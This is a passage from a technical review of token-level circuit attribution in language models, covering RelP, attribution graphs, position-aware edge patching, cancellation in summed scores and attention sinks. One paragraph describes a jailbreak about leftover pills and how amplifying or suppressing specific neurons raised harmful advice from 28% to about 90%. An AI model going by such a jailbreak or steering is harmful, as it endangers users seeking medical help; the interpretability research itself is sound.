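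However, the scores of all neurons do not add up to this total. Part of the signal bypasses each layer through the residual stream, and when a neuron acts only by exciting a later one, both receive the same credit, so adding scores over layers counts it twice. Conservation also doesn't guarantee that a neuron's score equals the effect of suppressing it. In the half-rule example, setting either number to zero would remove the whole 5.28, although each receives a score of only 2.64.

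### Testing the scores on subject-verb agreement

To test whether high-scoring neurons control the model's behaviour, Arora and colleagues used four sentence templates in which the verb must agree with the subject. For each template they computed scores on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the result on 40 held-out pairs. They kept the highest-scoring nodes, where a node is one neuron at one token, and set all the others to their mean activations. Let M be the ordinary model's average preference for the right verb form, C the preference with only the chosen nodes intact, and B the preference with every node at its mean. Then

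faithfulness = (C - B) / (M - B)

If M is 4, B is 1 and C is 3.7, faithfulness is 0.9, so the chosen nodes preserve 90% of the behaviour that suppressing every node removes. The researchers also ran the reverse test, suppressing only the chosen nodes. Here, a faithfulness near zero means that little of the behaviour survives without them.

With RelP, about 200 nodes came close to the ideal value on both tests. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, each with a separate node at every token, so this is a small share of the total. Integrated gradients needed more nodes for the same result. Circuits made of coordinates of the MLP block's output had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons.

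RelP's advantage over a plain gradient method may depend on the size of the unit being scored. On a benchmark that scores the connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, both methods had an average error of 0.08. But *RelP* reports closer agreement with measured effects than the plain gradient, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

The agreement test shows that a small set of neuron-token nodes can control a choice between two words. It doesn't show that separating the tokens was necessary, because the researchers did not compare these circuits with circuits that merge each neuron's tokens. The templates also suit token-level nodes, although early layers are hard to average across sentences even with templates. When evaluating circuits in a similar test, *RelP* left out the first third of each one because early components tend to process specific words that may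 not recur in held-out sentences.

Token positions add to the explanation by showing where in the sentence different neurons affect the output. Arora and colleagues listed the neurons in a 500-node circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, this time with integrated-gradient scores. At the subject and the preposition, the highest-scoring neurons were mostly middle-layer neurons that encode the noun's number. At the last noun, they were mostly neurons in the final layers that encode the upcoming verb's number. The highest score there, 0.516, belonged to a layer-30 neuron that responds to singular nouns and pronouns such as "it". The model therefore appears to encode the subject's number, carry it to the end of the phrase and then use it to predict the verb.

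For some purposes the same researchers summed the scores over tokens. When they studied 10,000 addition problems, they gave each neuron one score per problem to find out which sums it responded to. These scores showed that several neurons mattered almost only when the answer ended in a particular digit, but they couldn't show where in the prompt the neurons acted.

### Connecting neurons at different tokens

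The arrows in a graph also need scores. RelP calculates the contribution of a source neuron at one token to a target neuron at the same or a later token by multiplying the source's activation by the gradient of the target's activation with respect to the source's. To express this contribution in units of the final output, Arora and colleagues divide it by the target's activation and multiply by the target's own score. For example, if the source contributes 0.5 to a target activation of 2, it accounts for a quarter of that activation. If the target's score is 0.6, the arrow's score is 0.15.

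An arrow can represent a total or a direct effect. If neuron A influences neuron C partly through neuron B, a graph of total effects counts that part twice, once in the arrow from A to C and once in the arrows through B. To get the direct effect, RelP stops the gradient at the MLP blocks between A and C. This effect bypasses other neurons but may still travel through attention heads.

Arora and colleagues tested the arrows by starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 500,000 possible arrows, and keeping only the strongest. Arrows for direct effects worked better than those for total effects or from integrated gradients, and about 100,000 of them were enough to exceed 80% faithfulness. So although relatively few neurons control verb agreement, there are far too many arrows between them for a person to read.

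### Tracing a two-step answer

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They traced backwards from the five highest next-word logits and kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the total, after excluding 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset.

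The trace returned 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 by hand because automatically generated descriptions of them looked meaningful, and sorted them into six groups labeled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by -4, -2, -1, 0, 2 or 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with capitals of other states. Changing the "capital", "Dallas", "say a capital" or "say Austin" group also altered the top answer, in ways the researchers judged consistent with the group's label. The top answer stayed the same whenever they changed the "state" group.

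The failure of the "state" group shows that a plausible label and a high score don't establish what a neuron does. Other neurons may carry the same information, the labels may be wrong, or the group may shift the answer's probability without changing which answer ranks first. The successes also call for caution, because the researchers selected which multipliers to show for each group, and a factor of -4 reverses an activation and quadruples it, which is a much stronger change than switching the neuron off. The explanation also left out the other 234 neurons.

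A follow-up on all 50 questions in their dataset is more convincing. The researchers multiplied the activation of the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron by values from 0 to 2. For most questions, scaling this one neuron by some value in that range changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Like the agreement test, this experiment measured next-word predictions, but the backward pass can start from a probe instead, as it did for the classifier of professors and nurses.

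### Pruning towards one output

The Dallas experiment follows earlier work at Anthropic on attribution graphs, in which every node except the outputs belongs to a particular token of one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to build these graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace the neurons with learned features from a separate network, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks with only a few features active at a time. They chose features because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, but note that neurons can also serve as nodes.

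An arrow's weight is the source feature's activation times a fixed coefficient, which sums over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads. As in RelP, the attention weights and normalisation divisors keep their values from the ordinary run. The weights of the arrows into a feature therefore add up to its input, before its activation threshold applies.

In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through features that promote its word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, and all three met in features that promote "DAG". A ranking of features that did not separate tokens might have included the same features, but could not have shown which word each letter came from.

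A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, since about a hundred features are active at each token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most direct or indirect influence on the output at one chosen token. Their default settings typically remove 90% of the nodes and reduce the explained share of behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

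For a probe, the equivalent target is its score at one reading position, and each reading position has its own graph. To explain a mean-pooled score, a researcher can start the backward pass from the mean and still keep a separate node for each position where a neuron fires.

Ameisen and colleagues describe two limits on what such a graph can explain. The first is that, because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to one token over another. In the acronym example, "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend, which the method doesn't capture. A neuron that influences a probe in this way would also receive too low a score.

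The second limit is that the replacement model may reach the same output by a different mechanism. When the largest set of features for an 18-layer model ran in place of the MLP blocks, it predicted the same next word as the original model on only half of the test prompts. The researchers add correction terms to each graph to make the output match exactly, but the mechanism may still differ. When they changed features to test this, the results generally agreed in character with the graph's predictions, with some deviations. A graph built from the model's own neurons needs no such corrections, although it still holds attention fixed.

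### Different wordings, different circuits

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace one prompt at a time and explain why an attention head attends to a particular token, a step that attribution graphs leave out. For each head, they look for the parts of earlier components' outputs whose removal would reduce the head's attention to that token below a threshold. Their circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the findings apply to neurons only by analogy.

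They gave models sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the right continuation is "Kelly". The prompts varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. They then compared the circuits from all the prompts that each model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups by name order, with no clear division by wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording.

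The same attention head moves the right name to the output in both groups in GPT-2 small, but it relies on different information in each. When the right name comes second, as "Kelly" does, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and the shared head attends to it because of that mark. When the right name comes first, the shared head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers regard them as suggestive. About 63% of the signals they tested in GPT-2 small had a description that passed their statistical check, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

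If neurons behave similarly, averaging token-level scores over every prompt for a task can combine different mechanisms into a graph that describes none of them. But prompts with the same structure had similar circuits, so a researcher doesn't have to interpret every prompt separately. It may be enough to trace many prompts, group those with similar circuits and examine one typical circuit from each group, as Franco and colleagues did. The groups have to be based on the traces because different features of a prompt matter in different models.

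## What adding up over tokens hides

Adding up each neuron's effects over tokens can rank an influential neuron too low and put a minor one at the top. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) describes both errors and measures how much they change a ranking. It scores edges, the connections that carry one model component's output to another, instead of neurons. The components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and the paper measures effects on the model's next-word prediction, not on a probe.

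### Cancellation and overestimation

Effects with opposite signs cancel in a sum. In the four-token example, suppression changed the probe's scores by -1.2, +1.2 and +0.6. These changes sum to +0.6, although their absolute values add up to 3.0. Without the +0.6 change, the sum would be zero and the neuron would rank at the bottom.

The other error is to overestimate neurons that have small effects at many tokens, ranking them above neurons that have one large effect. Suppose neuron A changes a probe's score by 2 at only one token of a ten-token text, while neuron B changes it by 0.3 at every token. The sums are 2 and 3, so B ranks higher, even though its effect at each token is less than a sixth of A's effect at that one token.

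Cancellation makes a graph miss important connections, and overestimation makes it include unimportant ones. Replacing the signed sum with the sum of the absolute values or the largest absolute value can avoid one or both problems. The table adds a neuron C, whose two effects cancel.

| Neuron | Effects in a ten-token text | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
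| A | 2 at one token | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 at every token | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | +2.5 at one token, -2.5 at another | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Each rule produces a different ranking. The signed sum puts B first and C last. It preserves the direction of the net effect but loses positive and negative effects that cancel across tokens.

The sum of absolute values puts C first but still ranks B above A, so it removes cancellation without correcting overestimation. It also loses the direction of the effect and keeps random errors from cancelling. If a neuron has no effect, but the estimate at each token is off by 0.05 in a random direction, the absolute values add up to 50 over 1,000 tokens. The signed sum would typically be within about 1.6 of zero.

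The largest absolute value ranks C first and B last. It preserves the size of the strongest local effect, but it doesn't distinguish a neuron that acts at one token from one that acts equally strongly at a hundred. It also depends on a single estimate, which may be an outlier.

Adding the positive and negative effects separately keeps more information than any of these. C has two scores, +2.5 and -2.5. A researcher can use them to calculate the signed and absolute sums, but not to tell which tokens the effects occurred at.

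For a probe, it also matters which positions the researcher adds up first. A next-word score has only one reading position, so Haklay and colleagues add over the positions where a component acts. A mean-pooled probe's score already combines the reading positions. In the four-token example, all the cancellation happens in that averaging, because the neuron's firing at token 2 alone produces the changes of -1.2, +1.2 and +0.6. The gradient of the mean score gives that firing position a net effect of +0.15, and taking its absolute value afterwards cannot recover the opposing effects. The researcher needs a separate gradient for each reading position to see them.

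### How much the rankings differ

Haklay and colleagues tested for both errors on GPT-2 small. They used the same kind of sentence as Franco and colleagues, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their metric is the logit of "Mary", the indirect object, minus the logit of "John".

To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges in two ways. The first ranking takes the absolute value of an edge's score at each token, then sums over tokens and sentences. The second sums the signed scores within each sentence, takes the absolute value of that total, then sums over sentences. Both take absolute values before combining sentences, so the rankings can differ only because of cancellation within a sentence.

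To measure overestimation, they compared the first ranking with one built by taking only the largest absolute value in each sentence and adding these values across sentences. The table shows the share of top edges in one ranking that are missing from the top of the other.

| Comparison | Top 1% of edges | Top 5% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 17.1% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Control for cancellation | 3.9% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
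| Overestimation | 17.5% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Control for overestimation | 3.6% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Two rankings can differ merely because they come from different sentences. The control measures this effect by applying the same summing rule to three subsets of the data and averaging the differences between each pair of rankings. Changing the rule altered the top 1% of the ranking more than four times as much as changing the sentences did.

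The order of the edges changed as well. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. For the top 1% of edges, the correlation was 0.760 in the cancellation test and 0.772 in the overestimation test, compared with about 0.985 in the controls.

The summing rule affects which edges rank at the top, though roughly five in six of the top edges are the same under either rule. These figures don't show which rule is right, because the sum of absolute values has the faults described above and so is not a ground truth.

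Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured cancellation as a share of the total effect. They studied five Pythia models on a copying task, in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears early in the prompt and the model has to continue a later "A B C" with "D". If c(e, i) is the score of edge e at token i, the share that survives signed summing is

R = Σₑ |Σᵢ c(e, i)| / Σₑ Σᵢ |c(e, i)|

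R was between 87% and 93%, so only 7% to 13% of the total cancelled. For the single neuron in the four-token example, the same ratio over reading positions is 0.6 / 3.0, or 20%.

Effects have little chance to cancel in the copying task. The researchers compared each prompt with a version that differed at only five tokens, and 64% to 74% of the total effect was at the last one, where the model makes its prediction. A mean-pooled probe reads every token, so a neuron's effects on it may be spread more evenly and cancel more. The low figure is also consistent with the 17.1% for GPT-2 small, because a modest amount of cancellation can remove a few edges from the top of a list if it is concentrated in those edges.

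### Position-aware edge attribution patching

To avoid both errors, Haklay and colleagues score every edge separately at each token. Their method extends edge attribution patching, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced as a fast way to rank edges by the absolute size of their scores. Taking the absolute value of an edge's total score does not recover effects that cancelled when they were summed over tokens.

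Edge attribution patching uses two runs of the model. One processes the original prompt, and the other processes a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with unrelated names. For an edge from component u to component v, let z be the output of u in the original run and z* its output in the counterfactual run. If M is the metric, the estimated effect of replacing z with z* along that edge alone is

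g(e) = (z* - z) · ∂M/∂(input to v)

This formula covers edges within one token, where v reads what u wrote to the same residual stream. An edge between tokens must pass through an attention head, which computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each token. The match score between token t and an earlier token i is the dot product of the query at t with the key at i. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, and the head's output at t is based on the weighted average of the values.

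Token i can therefore affect the head's output at token t through its value, which changes the content of the average, or through the match score, which changes the weights. The method scores these routes separately:

1. It takes one vector from the counterfactual run: the value at token i, the key at token i or the query at token t. It uses the new query only for the match with token i.
2. It recomputes the head's output at token t with that vector in place and everything else unchanged.
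3. It multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient of M with respect to that output.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with equal match scores, so each gets a weight of one half. Their values are 4 and 0, so the head's output is 2. M rises by 0.5 for each unit of output.

| Vector replaced | What changes | New output | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the first token | Value falls from 4 to 0 | 0 | -1.0 |
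| Key at the first token | Match score rises by 1.1, weight rises to 3/4 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Query at the reading token | Match score falls by 1.1, weight falls to 1/4 | 1 | -0.5 |

The routes between these two tokens have opposite signs, so adding their scores would hide part of the effect. RelP and Anthropic's attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they capture only the value route. The method of Haklay and colleagues also credits components that act by redirecting attention, although it still uses a linear estimate for everything after the head.

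They then build the circuit backwards from the output at the last token. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit, stopping when the circuit reaches the chosen size. Finally, they remove any components that have no path from the input. The full graph for the indirect-object task has about 593,000 edges on average in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, so it is essential to estimate the scores without a separate model run for each edge.

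A researcher can apply the method to a probe by replacing M with the probe's score at one reading position. Scoring single neurons would also require splitting each MLP block into its neurons, which would make the graph much larger.

### Grouping tokens by role

Token-level scores are hard to average over ordinary texts because their token positions don't line up. For example, "The war lasted from 1453" and "The Black Plague lasted from 1346" use different numbers of words for the subject, so the words after it are at different positions in the two sentences.

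Haklay and colleagues address this with a schema, which divides each text into consecutive spans and gives each span a role. "War" and "Black Plague" both become the subject, and the graph treats each as a single position. For texts in a dataset D, the score of an edge e between two spans is

G(e) = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σ g(e′)

where the inner sum runs over all token-level edges e′ in text x that connect the same components and run from a token in the first span to a token in the second. To test the circuit on a particular text, the researchers convert each edge between spans back into all the token-level edges it represents.

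The inner sum adds signed scores, so effects can still cancel within a span. If an edge scores +3 at "Black" and -3 at "Plague", its score for the subject is zero. Effects can also cancel between texts, and longer spans can accumulate more small effects. A schema reduces the errors only if its boundaries separate tokens with different roles.

A researcher can write the schema by hand. For the indirect-object sentences, Haklay and colleagues used nine spans, with separate ones for each name and for phrases such as "to the store". They needed a second schema for sentences with the names in the other order, because a single schema would have had to put both names in one span, mixing the signals they wanted to separate. Franco and colleagues' circuits for GPT-2 small also split by name order, which supports treating the two orders separately.

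A language model can write the schema instead. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three groups of five sentences, asked for a schema for each group, and then had it merge the three into one. Claude then applied the merged schema to the same 15 sentences, with up to three attempts at each. If it failed on 20% or more of them, the process started again.

In one version, the prompt also marked the tokens that most influenced the model under study. The researchers multiplied each token's embedding by the gradient of the metric, took the size of the result, applied a softmax across tokens, and marked those with above-average values. They asked Claude to give a token its own span if it was important in many sentences.

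The researchers checked the results for validity and correctness. An application of the schema is valid if the spans appear in the right order and every token belongs to exactly one span, which a program can verify. Its correctness is the share of spans that match those a person marks using the same schema. The researchers required at least 90% of a dataset to be valid. They discarded the invalid sentences but kept incorrect ones, because finding those automatically is impractical.

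They ran the process three times for each task and used the run with the highest validity. Across tasks and models, the chosen runs had a validity of 92.4% to 100% and a correctness of 81.5% to 100%. Individual runs were less reliable, and one produced valid divisions for only 48.1% of sentences. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o did not meet the validity threshold.

Other groupings are coarser. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages the model's activations over each turn of a conversation and builds graphs with separate nodes for each turn instead of each token. This keeps graphs of long conversations small. But an average gives every token equal weight, even though the paper notes that models may concentrate information about a sentence at its full stop, or about a name at its last token.

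### How well position-aware circuits work

Haklay and colleagues tested their circuits on three tasks, using 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They measured soft faithfulness, which is the circuit's metric value divided by the full model's. They also measured hard faithfulness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same top next word.

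In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Position-aware circuits were about as faithful as merged ones on this task, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes on the indirect-object task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on Winobias, a test of gender bias, in Llama-3-8B.

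Part of the saving in edges follows from the design, because selecting a merged edge keeps its copy at every token. In a 15-token prompt, selecting 100 merged edges keeps about 1,500 token-level edges, many of them useless. A person may still find 100 merged edges easier to read than 300 token-level edges. The position-aware method also adds the query, key and value edges between tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding cancellation and overestimation.

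Circuits based on automatically written schemas were about as faithful as those based on handwritten ones when Claude had information about which tokens were important. With this information, Claude split the starting year in the Greater-Than task into its first two and last two digits, as the human schema did. Without it, Claude kept all four digits together, and small circuits were less faithful. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3-8B, however, the type of schema made no clear difference across the three runs.

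The Winobias results show that selecting edges by absolute score, even at individual tokens, can produce a small circuit that behaves differently from the full model. In one prompt, a doctor offers a nurse apples because "she had too many of them", and the model has to name the person "she" refers to. The right answer is "doctor" and the biased answer is "nurse". The researchers used only prompts on which Llama-3-8B gave the biased answer. Small circuits often gave the right answer, and the bias returned as the circuits grew. The reversal was stronger when the circuit separated token positions. The researchers suggest that the circuits contain components that influence both answers, so a partial set can favor one answer over the other.

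Researchers have no agreed standard for a good schema, and a schema requires every text to contain the same spans in the same order. A misuse probe runs on prompts of every kind, which rarely meet this requirement. A researcher may therefore have to compare tokens within one text at a time, or use broad groups such as the user's message and the model's answer.

### When the signed total is the right answer

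A researcher who adds signed effects can argue that cancellation sometimes reflects the model's behavior rather than an error in the method. If a neuron raises a mean-pooled probe's score by 2.5 at one token and lowers it by 2.5 at another, suppressing it leaves the pooled score unchanged. An engineer deciding whether to remove the neuron needs the signed sum, which is zero here. The sum of absolute values would rank the neuron highly for effects that don't change the pooled score.

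The same reply applies to overestimation. In the ten-token text, neuron B changes the mean by 0.3 and neuron A changes it by 0.2, so B matters more to that mean-pooled probe. Ranking A first is right only if the researcher wants the strongest local effect, or if the probe takes the highest token score and A acts at the token with that score. For a mean-pooled probe, a signed sum of measured effects is exact when taken over the positions the probe reads, but only approximate when taken over the positions where the neuron fires.

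Small effects spread over many tokens can also matter in real models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a contrasting prompt. Replacing the attention output of layer 18 had no visible effect at any single token, but it had a large effect at all 34 tokens together. The researchers attribute this to small contributions at several tokens. The contributions may also interact, so that replacing them all together has more effect than the sum of the separate replacements. In either case, a ranking by the largest token-level effect would have missed the layer.

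*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) offers weaker support for pooled scores. The researchers pooled attribution scores over the tokens of a generated text, selected the ten learned features with the largest totals, and strengthened or weakened them. This changed the scores of the target words more clearly than doing the same to ten random features. Random features are easy to beat, so the test doesn't show whether token-level scores would have found better features.

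The reply does not justify adding up effects before building a graph. Two arrows can each matter for the mechanism even if their effects on the output cancel, and a neuron with a net effect of zero on one text may have a large effect on another. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces learned features in an image-generating diffusion model, first builds a graph with a separate node for each position and then merges each feature's nodes by adding their signed scores. Merging first would leave out any feature whose effects cancel. It also keeps a map of where each merged feature is active, so a reader can still see, for instance, that a feature responds to the words "red house on the left". A researcher who wants one score per neuron for a probe can follow the same order.

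### From edges to neurons and probes

The percentages for GPT-2 small and Pythia can't be applied directly to individual neurons. An MLP block's output combines thousands of neurons, so opposite effects at two tokens may come from different neurons, each with an effect that keeps the same sign. In that case, individual neurons would show less cancellation than the block. But effects from different neurons can also cancel within the block at a single token, and a score for the whole block doesn't show this.

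Some later studies score single neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between two paired prompts by the gradient of the model's prediction. It computes this score only at the last token of the prompt, then adds the scores over examples. Using only the last token avoids adding over tokens, but a neuron that acts only at an earlier token, such as the subject of a sentence, gets no score.

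*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to score neurons at selected tokens, including tokens before the prediction. It treats the scores as hypotheses, which the researchers test by changing a neuron's activation and measuring the effect on the output. For neurons at earlier tokens, they repeat the test while holding fixed the value that an attention head reads. If the effect shrinks, the neuron had been acting through that head. This tests a neuron at the token where it fires, though the output is still the model's next word.

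*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a metric closer to a probe's output. It applies position-aware edge attribution patching to models that rate texts and measures effects on the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Like a probe's score, the expected rating is a graded number, but it comes from the model's output, and the components are again attention heads and MLP blocks. Some prompt pairs raise the rating and others lower it, so adding their raw scores would cancel real effects. The paper therefore corrects for each pair's direction before combining the scores.

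A researcher can measure the cancellation for a particular probe by calculating R from the neurons' effect tables. If R is near 1, signed summing loses little. If R is low, the neurons' effects differ in sign between tokens, and the researcher should keep the tokens separate at least until the graph is complete.

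## How far a neuron's effect travels between tokens

The word that makes a neuron fire, the token where it fires and the token where it changes the output can be far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, these distances seem to depend on the neuron's layer. Neurons in the earliest layers respond mainly to nearby words but can affect distant tokens, whereas neurons in late layers depend on distant words and affect tokens closer to where they fire.

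### Two routes through attention

Suppressing a neuron can change the content that a later attention head copies, or it can change the head's attention weights. For a head's output at token j, let A(j, k) be the weight on token k and z(k) the vector the head copies from it, with primes for the run with the neuron off. The head's output at j changes by

Σₖ A(j, k) [z′(k) - z(k)] + Σₖ [A′(j, k) - A(j, k)] z′(k)

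The left sum is the change in copied content. If the neuron is suppressed only at token i, this sum has one term in the next attention layer, because nothing has changed at the other tokens yet. The right sum is the effect of shifted attention. It can involve every token up to j, because any weight that one token loses goes to the others. Suppressing a neuron at one token can therefore make a head copy more from tokens where the neuron never fired.

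Where the output changes depends on which of the head's three vectors the neuron feeds into.

| Vector that changes at the firing position | Where the head's output can change | Whose content the head gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Value (the content that heads copy) | Firing position and later tokens | The firing position's |
| Key (what later tokens match against) | Firing position and later tokens | Any token up to the reading position |
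| Query (what the token looks for) | Firing position only | Any token up to the firing position |

Later layers can carry any of these changes further. A table of effects measured by suppression includes all three but doesn't separate them, whereas RelP includes only the value route.

### What a neuron responds to and what it affects

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues describe each neuron with two attribution profiles. Let a be the neuron's activation at one firing position, e(i) the embedding vector of input token i, and m(k) the logit of a possible next word k. The profiles are the lists

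Attr(i) = e(i) · ∂a/∂e(i), for every token i in the prompt

Contrib(k) = a · ∂m(k)/∂a, for every candidate word k

Attr is the input profile and Contrib is the output profile. For a probe, the scores s(j) replace the logits, and the output profile estimates one row of the effect table with the signs reversed.

Arora and colleagues use the profiles to group neurons that play similar roles. They calculate the cosine similarity between two neurons' input profiles, which is 1 if the profiles point the same way and -1 if they are opposite, and do the same for the output profiles. They replace negative values with zero and take the harmonic mean of the two similarities, 2pq/(p + q). If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. Two neurons therefore get a high score only if they respond to the same words and also promote the same words. The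 researchers average this score over the prompts in which both neurons appear, then use a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into a chosen number of groups.

They tested this on questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost no pair of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs when a standard algorithm (k-means) clustered the joined profiles. But the groups overlapped considerably, scoring 0.19 on a measure of separation where 1 means clearly distinct.

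Suppressing one group, which a language model labelled "Dallas Texas", lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Suppressing most other groups had little effect, so this one evidently carries some of the information about which state the question concerns. The result was weaker for California. With the "Los Angeles California" group suppressed, "Sacramento" still had a probability of 89.1%, compared with 93% or 94% when most other groups were suppressed. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the clustering may have missed some of the relevant ones.

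The profiles can also link an output to a word much earlier in the prompt. Arora and colleagues studied a jailbreak in which a user complains of "ridiculous" advice and then asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that "ridiculous" triggers raised this to 90%, and suppressing 13 neurons that "pills" triggers raised it to 88%. Some of the increase may reflect general damage, since incoherent answers rose from 5% to 13% with the doubling and to 21% with the suppression.

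### Measuring the distances

To find out how far back in a text tokens affect a neuron's firing, Arora and colleagues randomly chose 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran the model on 1,000 web documents, cut to 128 tokens each, and computed input profiles for the 20 texts on which each neuron was most active. The eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers, and less and less in deeper layers. In most layers, then, a heat map of only the firing position and the few preceding words omits much of what made the neuron fire.

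To measure effects on the output, the researchers took 100 documents of the same length. At every position, they calculated how much each neuron contributed to the logit of the actual next word, then found the strongest contributor in each layer. In layer 0, the strongest neuron was at an earlier token more than half the time. The distances were shorter in later layers, as the architecture suggests, because fewer attention layers remain to carry the effect.

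The layer-0 figure doesn't mean that most of that layer's effect comes from earlier tokens. The strongest neuron counts as local only if it is at the output's own position, and there are up to 126 earlier positions where it could be instead. If every position were equally likely, it would be local only about 4% of the time. The experiment also covers only the strongest neuron, and the others may be closer.

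Both experiments hold attention fixed, so they miss neurons that act by changing attention, and documents of 128 tokens can't show effects over longer distances. The output result also concerns next-word logits. Fewer attention layers separate a neuron from a probe in the middle of the model than from the logits, so the neuron's effects on the probe's score have fewer chances to travel between tokens.

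### The beginning-of-text token

A beginning-of-text token precedes every Llama prompt, and Arora and colleagues left it out of these measurements. In later layers, most of a neuron's input attribution went to this token, although it carries no information about the prompt. They suspect, but did not test, that this happens because late neurons rely on attention for information about earlier words, and the first token is an attention sink that draws much of that attention.

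*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the highest attention weight in 98% of heads. One explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, so the spare weight goes to a token where it has little effect. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that the vector a typical head copies from the first token in GPT-2 medium is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head that attends only to the first token therefore contributes very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reading, because in deeper layers, removing the heads that attend most to the first token tends to have the least effect.

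A token with a small vector can still receive a large attribution if the attention head gives it enough weight. Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on the first token, whose vector has length 1, and the vectors at the other tokens have length 19.4. The first token then contributes 0.95 and the others together contribute at most 0.97, so the first token's share can be as large as that of all the others combined.

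The first token can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same in every prompt that begins with that token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early MLP blocks in Llama and Qwen models write extremely large values into a few of its coordinates. Normalisation then shrinks the other coordinates to almost nothing, leaving a nearly constant vector that many heads learn to match. At least 98% of the vocabulary in each model they tested produced these large values when placed first, so the effect depends mainly on position.

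Very few neurons may be responsible for the first token's large vector. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) suppressed a small set of LLaMA-2 neurons that write strongly at the first token, which greatly reduced the size of its vector. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first layer's entire MLP output at this token in Llama 3 8B, and no attention sinks formed anywhere in the model. Suppressing a neuron only at the first token could therefore change attention at every later token. This is a reason to exclude the first token when suppressing a neuron across the whole sequence, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* does.

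Leaving the first token out of an input profile makes it easier to compare neurons. Suppose one neuron's profile is 8 for the first token, 1 for "Dallas" and 0 for "capital", and another's is 8, 0 and 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, even though the neurons respond to different words. Without the first token, the similarity is 0.

But the remaining entries no longer add up to the neuron's activation, and in late layers they may account for less than half of it. The profile also loses information about attention. A head copies the same vector from the first token in every prompt, so the amount it copies can vary only with the attention weight. A change in that amount would have shown that the head was more active on one text than on another. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks carry global information that affects a model's output. In a model with causal attention,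 the content of a fixed first token can't provide information about the prompt, but the amount of attention it receives could, and so could the content of later sinks.

Excluding one token may also leave other sinks in place. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the beginning-of-text token with the one at position 16 in three models. The sink moved with the beginning-of-text token, but another formed at the first position, which now held an ordinary word. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and newlines can become sinks too. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a sink still forms at the first position in models without a beginning-of-text token. In those models, excluding that position removes a real word from the profile.

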